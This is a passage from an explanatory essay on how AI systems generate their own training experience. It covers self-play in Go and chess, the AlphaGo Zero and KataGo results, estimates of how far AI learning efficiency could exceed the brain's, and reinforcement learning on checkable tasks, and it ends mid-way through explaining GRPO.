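# Self-Generated Training Experience: Self-Play, Reinforcement Learning on Checkable Tasks, and AI Learning Beyond the Human Brain

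## The claim that AI can make its own training experience

Machine-learning systems get their abilities from data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. People have supplied most of their training data: books, websites, computer code, and later worked answers and ratings that companies paid for. A system can also produce its own training data, called self-generated experience, by acting, playing or attempting tasks. For example, it can play a game against itself, or attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and then learn from the record of what it tried and how the attempt turned out. Self-play is the special case in which the system's opponent or partner is a copy or an earlier version of itself.

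The idea that AI can make its own training experience is old in game-playing programs, and it has become central to AI research as good human text has grown scarcer. It also bears on the estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) that AI software could improve by many factors of ten before it reaches any hard limit. Much of that improvement depends on the assumption that a machine could learn from more and better data than any human receives, and people or machines would have to produce that data.

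### What counts as self-generated experience

Curated human data is the easiest to distinguish from self-generated experience, because people write, select or demonstrate the material and the model imitates it. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of OpenAI's "Project Mercury", which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Practice tasks that people design, such as those the startup Mechanize builds from real software, are a borderline case. People create the tasks, but the model generates the experience each time its developer runs it on them.

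Text that a model writes and nobody checks is harder to classify, since no person wrote it. Suppose a developer asks a language model for ten thousand pages on organic chemistry and trains the next model on the result. The pages are new, but the procedure includes no way to separate correct pages from wrong ones, and the model attempted no task at which it could fail. That changes with the addition of a checker, which is any procedure that scores an attempt without a human judging it, such as the rules of a game, a test that a piece of code must pass, or a proof assistant (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof). *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a common method in which a model produces many mathematics problems and its developers keep only the ones that check out for training. The field calls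 both the chemistry pages and the verified problems "synthetic data", which causes much confusion.

Unchecked text has a further weakness because, as Silver and Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), a learner will soon outstrip any fixed procedure for generating data. They want data that improves as the learner does. A learner's own attempts have that property, because a stronger player produces stronger games. Forethought adds that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human material.

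People also generate their own training experience. A toddler does it by dropping a spoon repeatedly, and a pianist does it by practising one bar until they play it correctly. David Silver, a computer scientist at University College London who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, has drawn a similar comparison. The magazine Physics World reports a talk in which he played a sped-up video of a baby picking up toys, handling them and putting them down, to illustrate a different way a system might learn.

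People can fit in much less of this than AI can. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, began with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. A mathematician who finished one proof an hour, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need about 34,000 years to produce that many. A pianist must also do all her own practice, whereas a developer can run many copies of a model at once and train a single network on everything they did.

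Mental rehearsal avoids some of the limits of physical practice, since imagining a tennis serve requires no court or partner. But a person can rehearse only as fast as one brain allows, and has only their own imagination to tell them whether the serve would have worked. The closest machine counterpart is what Silver and Sutton call a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can test plans before acting.

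So far, people seem to learn far more than machines do from each hour of experience. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars, according to Transformer. But machines have far more experience to learn from, so which learner is more efficient depends on what one counts.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning from experience by trial and error. The learner has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In a language model, the network is the policy and each next word fragment is an action. An attempt is one complete try at a task, or one whole game. During or after the attempt, the learner receives a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went, and training adjusts the network to make the actions in well-rewarded attempts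 more probable. If π is the policy, τ an attempt and R(τ) its reward, training looks for the policy that maximises J(π) = E[R(τ)], the average reward over attempts τ that π itself produces. Because the policy produces the attempts it learns from, changing the policy also changes the data, whereas a model that imitates human text learns from a fixed dataset. When a checker supplies R(τ), the whole loop can run without a person.

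### How much room there is above the brain

Davidson and Houlden ask how far a software intelligence explosion could go, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. With no new chips, progress has to come from getting more out of each unit of computation. Those gains must eventually stop, since no software will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden call the stopping point the effective limits of software. They measure the distance to it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, with the human brain as a milestone on the way.

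Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the brain does the equivalent of perhaps 1e15 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps in which engineers count computation) per second, and that a lifetime of learning lasts thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds. Multiplying these figures gives 1e24 FLOP, a one with 24 zeros, to train a human expert. They assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research will take 1e28 FLOP to train and, once running, will do as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert. The system would then need 10,000 times as much computation as the brain to learn the same work, putting it 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below human training efficiency. Because both totals are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2–6 OOMs.

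They estimate that there are a further 4–10 orders of magnitude above the brain, a figure they build up from seven ways a machine could improve on human learning.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime holds | 10–100,000x | 1–5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| Data of higher quality | 3–300x | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100x | 0.5–2 |
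| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30x | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |

The last four rows have nothing to do with data. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse changes only in response to its neighbours, while the standard training method for neural networks uses the final error to adjust every connection. People differ widely in ability, so a learner that combined all the favourable variations might be far more capable than any one person. The genome that encodes the brain's learning algorithm holds at most about 1e9 bits, and an AI could write a far more complicated one. Copies of an AI might also exchange their internal states directly, whereas people have to talk.

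Multiplying the seven low ends gives about 7,000, and multiplying the seven high ends gives about 1e14, so the raw range is roughly 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of that range was implausibly high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice under different headings, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs. They do not say which rows' estimates should be lower.

The three data rows account for at least half of the raw total. Their low ends multiply to 90 (10 × 3 × 3), or about 2 OOMs, and their high ends to 300 million (100,000 × 10 × 300), or about 8.5. The other four rows add 2 to 5.5 OOMs. Without better data, a machine that had caught up with the brain would therefore have 2–5.5 OOMs left to gain, instead of the raw 4–14.

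The row for the shortage of data is the largest and the least certain, because it rests on a comparison with language models. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation does best to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). If synapses count as parameters, the brain has perhaps 1e14 of them, and it takes in about 1e9 data points over thirty years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla standard, the brain is far too large for that amount of data. According to a calculation that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu did for the paper, a much smaller network trained on somewhat more data should match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden call this a naive extrapolation and grant that the brain may follow different scaling rules.

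Davidson and Houlden interpret their OOMs by holding computation fixed and asking how much more capable the learner could become. To use this room, a learner with the brain's own budget of 1e24 FLOP would need about 1.8e12 data points for a network of about 9e10 parameters, according to the Chinchilla ratio and the usual rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per data point. At one data point per second, that is about 1,800 lifetimes of thirty years each. The internet holds that much text, but not that much that is both relevant and better than what experts produce, which is what the other two data rows require. The relevance row is based on the fact that an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on study that bears on AI research, and probably much less, given the time spent on subjects like poetry and history. The quality row is based on the observation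 that people learn faster from an outstanding teacher, and on the supposition that AI could assemble even better material, including demonstrations of performance well above the human level.

None of the rows includes an explanation of where such data would come from. The quality row comes closest, since it mentions data sets that an AI curates, but Davidson and Houlden say they do not model how synthetic data generation might work. They also concede that developers may have to use significant computation to make good data, which past progress did not require.

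They also say that their estimate of the distance to effective limits rests on "a fair amount of guesswork" and implies gains far beyond anything on record. The largest historical case they cite is a fall of 2 OOMs, over three years, in the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, adds the same 4–10 OOMs to an assumed gap of 5 below the brain, for a total of 9–15, but it reuses the 4–10 figure and so doesn't independently support it.

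The claim still matters a good deal to the forecast. Adding the gap between current AI and the human brain to the room for improvement beyond the brain gives 6–16 OOMs. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the software that uses it, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden translate this distance into 6–16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In their simulations, the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The ten-year outcomes require effective limits more than 10 OOMs away and returns to research that hold up until software gets close to those limits. Without the data rows, the total distance falls to 4–11.5 OOMs, and little of that range is above 10.

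### Three meanings of efficiency

Sample efficiency measures how few attempts or data points a learner needs to reach a given skill, whatever their source. Human-data efficiency counts only the data people produced. Compute efficiency counts FLOP, including those used to generate the experience.

Suppose two learners reach the same level on a set of programming exercises. Learner A studies 10,000 human-written solutions. Learner B sees 100 human-written solutions, then makes a million attempts of its own, which a checker scores.

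| | Learner A | Learner B | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points in all | 10,000 | 1,000,100 | A, by 100x |
| Human-written solutions | 10,000 | 100 | B, by 100x |
| Computation | 1e20 FLOP | 1e21 FLOP | A, by 10x |

B is preferable when human experts are scarce, but not when chips are. The figure in the computation row can also change while the other two stay the same. If B ran on a network a hundred times smaller and still needed a million attempts, it would use only 1e19 FLOP, less than A, but would still need a hundred times as many samples.

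Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between these. Forethought measures sample efficiency by how much real-world data an AI needs to learn a job, so an AI that trains on simulated work counts as more sample efficient. On a strict count it would be less so, because every simulated attempt is a sample. Forethought's measure is closer to human-data efficiency. The same essay defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data, as though the two always fell together, but B's case shows that they may not.

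Davidson and Houlden's estimate concerns compute efficiency, or capability per unit of computation. The 1e24 FLOP for the brain, the 1e28 for the AI and the effective limits all measure this, because the scenario holds the number of chips fixed. By this measure, an AI that learns without human teachers makes progress only if its own attempts do not use more computation than they save.

### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

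David Silver and Richard Sutton have given the best-known answer to where better data might come from. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play alone. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award.

Silver and Sutton begin with history. In what they roughly call the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, all closed problems with exactly defined rewards, but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. In the era of human data, a single language model could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise a contract, but the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important domains, partly because the supply of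 data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and partly because human data does not contain theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. To illustrate the second point, they imagine an agent that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. An agent from 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making predictions and running experiments, while an agent that only studied its contemporaries would have kept their explanations.

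The era of experience is supposed to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of game-playing systems to discover knowledge for themselves. Agents would learn continuously over months or years, whereas today's chatbots mostly start afresh with each conversation. They would act through software, instruments and robots as well as dialogue, and work out their own ways of reasoning, which need not resemble human language.

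The heart of the proposal is the reward. Language models that learn from feedback mostly learn from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement: an expert looks at an answer and rates it before anyone has seen what follows from it. An agent with such a teacher cannot discover a strategy that the teacher fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards instead, signals that arise from the environment. A health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent looking for a stronger material from measurements of tensile strength in a simulator. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten the cake and reports that it was good is measuring a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe is guessing at one. (The cake-eater is still not a checker in the sense above, because a human does the scoring.)

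A fixed reward such as heart rate would make for a rather narrow assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" outlines a way for users to steer it. A second neural network would choose and combine reward signals to suit the user's goal, such as "improve my fitness", and would adjust the mixture when the user was dissatisfied. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of autonomous learning. Agents that learn from the physical world would still have to wait for results, since a drug trial, for example, can't be finished overnight. The paper lists this delay as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI self-improvement.

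Silver and Sutton do not seem to mean quite the same thing by "experience". In a WIRED interview of April 2026, which the essay *The Shape of the Ask* summarises, Silver said future systems would learn partly from simulated experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Yet Sutton and Silver had offered AlphaProof, which practised inside a formal proof system, as an early sign of the new era. Self-generated experience, as used here, covers games, simulators and proof systems as well as the physical world, which is broader than Sutton would accept.

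Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him describing its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By September 2026 the company had a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

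### The argument in five premises

Davidson and Houlden describe room for improvement but don't say where the data would come from. Silver and Sutton describe a source of data, though they don't estimate how much improvement is possible. Together, their positions lead to an argument that neither pair states in quite this form.

1. A system can generate experience without practical limit. Human text is finite and a human life is short, but a machine can go on playing or attempting tasks for as long as it has chips to run on. This would supply the missing quantity of data.
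2. Developers, or the system itself, can aim that experience at the system's weaknesses. It would then practise what it cannot yet do and waste little time on the rest, which would supply the relevance.
3. A checker can score the experience without humans. If people had to judge each attempt, their working hours would cap the supply, and their understanding might cap the quality.
4. Learning from this experience takes skill past the human level. The attempts of a superhuman performer would then be the superhuman demonstrations that the quality row of the estimate calls for.
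5. The skill carries over to work that matters. In the scenario that Davidson and Houlden study, that work is AI research; a program that only plays Go better than any person speeds up nothing else.

The conclusion is that AI can learn more efficiently than the brain. Here "more efficiently" must mean with less computation for the same skill, or with more skill for the same computation, because only that would fill the headroom in the estimate. Someone who accepts all five premises but takes the phrase to mean "with less help from people" reaches a weaker conclusion that learner B already satisfies.

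## Self-play in board games

Researchers have tested the first four premises most thoroughly in board games, especially Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board wins. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, hand-written rules of thumb worked well for programs that played chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but nobody found any that worked for Go. Go programs had to learn from records of human games or from self-play.

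DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human moves and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned from self-play alone.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero's single neural network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the board position with its recent history and θ is the network's parameters. The output p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters start at random values, so play in the first games is nearly random.

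Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores ways the game might continue. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every step along the way it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

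Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through a. P(a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high P(a) that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits to the move increase, so the search begins with the moves the network rates highly and later concentrates on those that have turned out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the resulting v into the Q of every move on the path.

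The program then converts the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. Suppose that, early in a game, the network gives move A a probability of 70%, move B 10%, and the other moves 20% in total. The search finds that the opponent can answer A by capturing a large group of stones, while B still looks good. After 1,600 simulations it has tried B 1,200 times, A 256 times and the other moves 144 times, so π gives B 75%, A 16% and the rest 9%.

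For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move with the most visits. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any legal move has a chance of being tried. The game ends when both players pass, when one side resigns a hopeless position, or after 722 moves. The rules then determine the winner, and the program stores every position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

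Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network put v at +0.4 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96, and training lowers v for similar positions. The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the example above it is about 1.93 (counting the other moves as one), and it would fall to its minimum of 0.73 if the network matched the search's probabilities of 75% for B, 16% for A and 9% for the rest. The third term is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared parameters. It discourages large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

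The improved network then guided the next round of searches, and the loop repeated. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and took its place if it won more than 55%. Training drew positions only from the latest 500,000 games, so weak early games soon dropped out and the data improved, as Silver and Sutton want.

### Why the search supplies better targets than the network

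A network trained to match its own move probabilities would have no error to correct. It could learn from results alone, but a game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves and produces one win or loss, which is little evidence about which moves were good. The search provides a separate target for every position.

That target is usually better than the network's first guess because the search has examined what follows. A network may rate move A highly when given only the current position, yet give a poor rating to the position after the reply that refutes it. Averaging over many positions also helps because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel out, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero. Near the end of a game, the search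 also reaches finished positions, which the program scores by the rules instead of estimating.

The size of the advantage is clear from a test that DeepMind ran on the finished AlphaGo Zero. Go and chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. The same network with search, at five seconds a move, had a rating of 5,185. On the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should win about five games in a million. Training continually moves some of that extra strength from the search into the network, and the stronger network in turn makes the next search stronger. (Why computation can add knowledge that the rules already imply is a matter of theory that comes later.)

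### Results against programs that learned from people

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which lasted about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and taken several months to train. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

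This match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, since AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the self-taught player's to predict expert moves from a database of human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting expert moves, with an accuracy of about 60%.

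DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, on 29 million games of self-play over 40 days. DeepMind tested it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and included some hand-written Go features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, so the head start from human games did not make Master the stronger player in the end.

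AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences, and later it more often played variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about the "ladder", a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders only much later in training.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It dropped two features that had suited Go: extra training data from rotating and reflecting the board, and the requirement that a new network beat the old one before it could generate games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, Science, December 2018) reports that separate copies trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games. An earlier AlphaZero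 paper reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one general method could also be strong. However, each copy could play only the game it had trained on.

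### AlphaGo Zero and a human professional

These results show that self-play can exceed human skill at Go. Whether it does so efficiently depends on the three measures from the previous section. Using Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain, a professional's 10,000 hours of practice take 3.6e22 FLOP (10,000 × 3,600 × 1e15). If she spent all those hours playing one-hour games, she would have played 10,000 games. This total is assumed rather than measured, but even at ten fast games an hour it would be only 100,000.

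AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used a network of 20 blocks with two main layers each. Assuming the standard width, each layer applies about 590,000 parameters at each of the board's 361 points, with two operations per application, so evaluating one position takes about 1.7e10 FLOP. If a game lasted 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move required about 1.6e12 evaluations. Generating the games therefore took roughly 2.7e22 FLOP. Updating the network added less than 1% to this, since training used only about 1.4 billion positions.

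| | Professional | AlphaGo Zero, three days | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 10,000 | 4.9 million | Professional, by about 500x |
| Games by other people studied | Many | None | AlphaGo Zero |
| Computation | 3.6e22 FLOP | 2.7e22 FLOP | About equal |

The comparison in the table favours the professional because AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level of skill. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol, halfway through its three-day run. If it produced games at a steady rate, it needed only about 2.5 million games and 1.3e22 FLOP to do so. The 40-day run used far more compute, about 3.2e23 FLOP, and reached a strength that no person has.

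The professional also draws on a lifetime of other learning. She could see shapes, plan ahead and follow a teacher's explanation before she started playing Go, and her teachers passed on what people had learned over thousands of years of play. Davidson and Houlden's figure for thirty years of learning is 1e24 FLOP, about 37 times AlphaGo Zero's total. Only part of that should count toward Go, since the same thirty years also taught her to speak, cook and do everything else she does.

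The figure for the brain is even less certain. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e13 FLOP per second rather than 1e15, the professional's practice took only 3.6e20 FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero used 75 times as much. I therefore take the last row to show that the two totals are within a couple of orders of magnitude of each other, but not which is smaller.

Even so, this is much better than the gap of 4 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first AI able to automate AI research. One likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero was small. Its smaller network has around 24 million parameters, compared with perhaps 1e14 synapses in the brain, and it made up for this by training on hundreds of times more games than a person could play. The largest row in Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes the same tradeoff of a smaller network for far more data. The tradeoff worked in Go, but Go is a narrow case,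 because a network that only has to play Go can be small.

### How far the cost fell

Go programs can learn from self-play with much less computation than AlphaGo Zero's method used. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics chips (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. This was about 50 times less computation, a reduction of 1.7 orders of magnitude. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, though 5,000 TPUs running for the full 13 days reported in *Science* would come to about 178.

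Wu measured the contribution of each technique by training a version without it for about two days and estimating how much longer that version needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65x |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60x |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1.55x |
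| Varying the length of searches | 1.37x |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30x |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the training targets | 1.25x |

The first technique gets more information out of each game by using a map of who owned each point at the end. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the map, unlike the result alone, shows where the mistake was, so the network needs fewer games to correct itself.

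Varying the length of searches resolves a conflict between training the network to predict results and training it to choose moves. The network needs many games to learn to predict results, and short searches finish games faster. But to improve its move probabilities, it needs targets better than its own predictions, and longer searches produce better targets. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and trained only on those, using short searches on the rest to finish more games.

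The six gains multiply to a factor of about 9. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short test runs ended. He also attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

KataGo's full run produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games. With at most 1,000 evaluations for each long search and 200 for each short one, the run used no more than about 7e21 FLOP, a fifth of the computation in the professional's practice. But KataGo played nearly as many games as AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million. It saved most of its computation by using less on each game, and it remained hundreds of times less sample-efficient than a person. People devised the improvements, and none of these figures accounts for their research.

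KataGo's developers continued training it after Wu's original run, even though its methods required less compute. By the time *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) examined the program, its latest network had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much as the original run.

### What more computation buys

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied how performance improves with computation in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and played saved versions of them against each other.

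Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. Steady progress in these games therefore requires multiplying the computation at each step.

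Each extra row and column also multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued from 9 by 9 up to the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would need about 280 million times as much. Jones did not test boards that large, and a program can be superhuman while falling well short of perfect play. But his results qualify the first premise, because even with an endless supply of games, the available computing power limits how much a player can improve at a hard game.

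Jones also asked whether a player could make up for less training by searching more during a game. On the 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed him to cut search by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until there was no search left to cut. A developer can therefore choose whether to use more computation for training or for search. Training is done once and improves every later move, while search has to be repeated at each move, so a program that will play millions of games should train longer. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other at such similar rates. He suggested that this was because search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

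### Why these games suit self-play

Go, chess and Hex have exact rules, which is their most basic advantage for self-play. A computer can work out the position after any move without error and with very little computation, so it can produce games as fast as its chips allow. The search also depends on exact rules, because it has to follow lines of play that nobody has played. Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose a suitable version of the rules. Human scoring conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a formal alternative, Tromp-Taylor scoring.

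The rules also determine a winner, so the result of a game can be checked without error. Language models that train on checked answers need a similar way to check them.

In a two-player game where whatever helps one player hurts the other, training has a definite goal, which is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such a strategy. There is no such guarantee for Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate alliances.

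Finally, the opponent in self-play is always a close match, because it improves as the learner does. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and gets little idea of which moves were less bad, while a player who meets only beginners has no reason to improve. Wang and colleagues ran into the first problem when they trained a new network against a finished KataGo. Because a random network almost always lost, they had to start it against earlier, weaker versions and raise the difficulty as it began to win.

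### Positions that self-play misses

Self-play produces the positions that copies of the same player tend to reach. If neither copy tries a certain strategy, neither learns to answer it. This challenges the second premise, that a system will find its weaknesses through its own experience. In Go, the weaknesses that self-play missed were severe.

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

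Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It left KataGo with what looked like a comfortable lead and induced it to pass. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won under Tromp-Taylor scoring because some of its stones remained inside the area that KataGo seemed to control. A human scorer might well have given KataGo the game, so the result reflects the formal rules as much as KataGo's skill.

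The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a second adversary. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo failed to predict. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

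The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. Some researchers had expected such cycles, which resemble rock-paper-scissors, to disappear among strong players of games like Go. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. In separate work, Timbers and colleagues won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

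KataGo's developer responded to the attacks by adding them to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that attackers given more training could still beat the repaired versions. An existing ring attacker, trained further against the December 2023 version, won 65% of games. The developer added positions from that attack to KataGo's training data in February 2024. Another round of training then produced an attacker that formed a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. These win rates were lower than against the original KataGo, so the repairs helped, but KataGo still could not reliably handle positions that people handle easily.

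Unlike a human player's rivals, the attackers could play a frozen network any number of times without it learning from its defeats. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably be on guard in the next game. A program that kept learning during play might adapt too, though the repeated repairs suggest that it would need more than a few examples to learn the general pattern.

KataGo's weakness undermines the fourth premise only to a limited extent. KataGo is still far stronger than any person against opponents who try to play good Go, and its training did produce skill beyond the human level. The second premise needs a qualification, because KataGo did not find its own worst weakness by playing against copies of itself. Another program, built to look for that weakness, found it with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, and its games were also self-generated experience.

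## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in language models

In Go, the rules generate the positions and decide who won. A language model solving an equation or writing a program has no opponent, but a computer can often check the result almost as reliably. It can compare the final number with a known answer, run the code against tests, or pass a proof to a proof assistant. Researchers call training on the results of such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe RLVR as the key driver behind models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

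### How one training step works

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models. Suppose the task is an equation whose solution the developer knows to be 12. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each word fragment at random according to its own probabilities. The checker gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is 12 and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight attempts get a 1.

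The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

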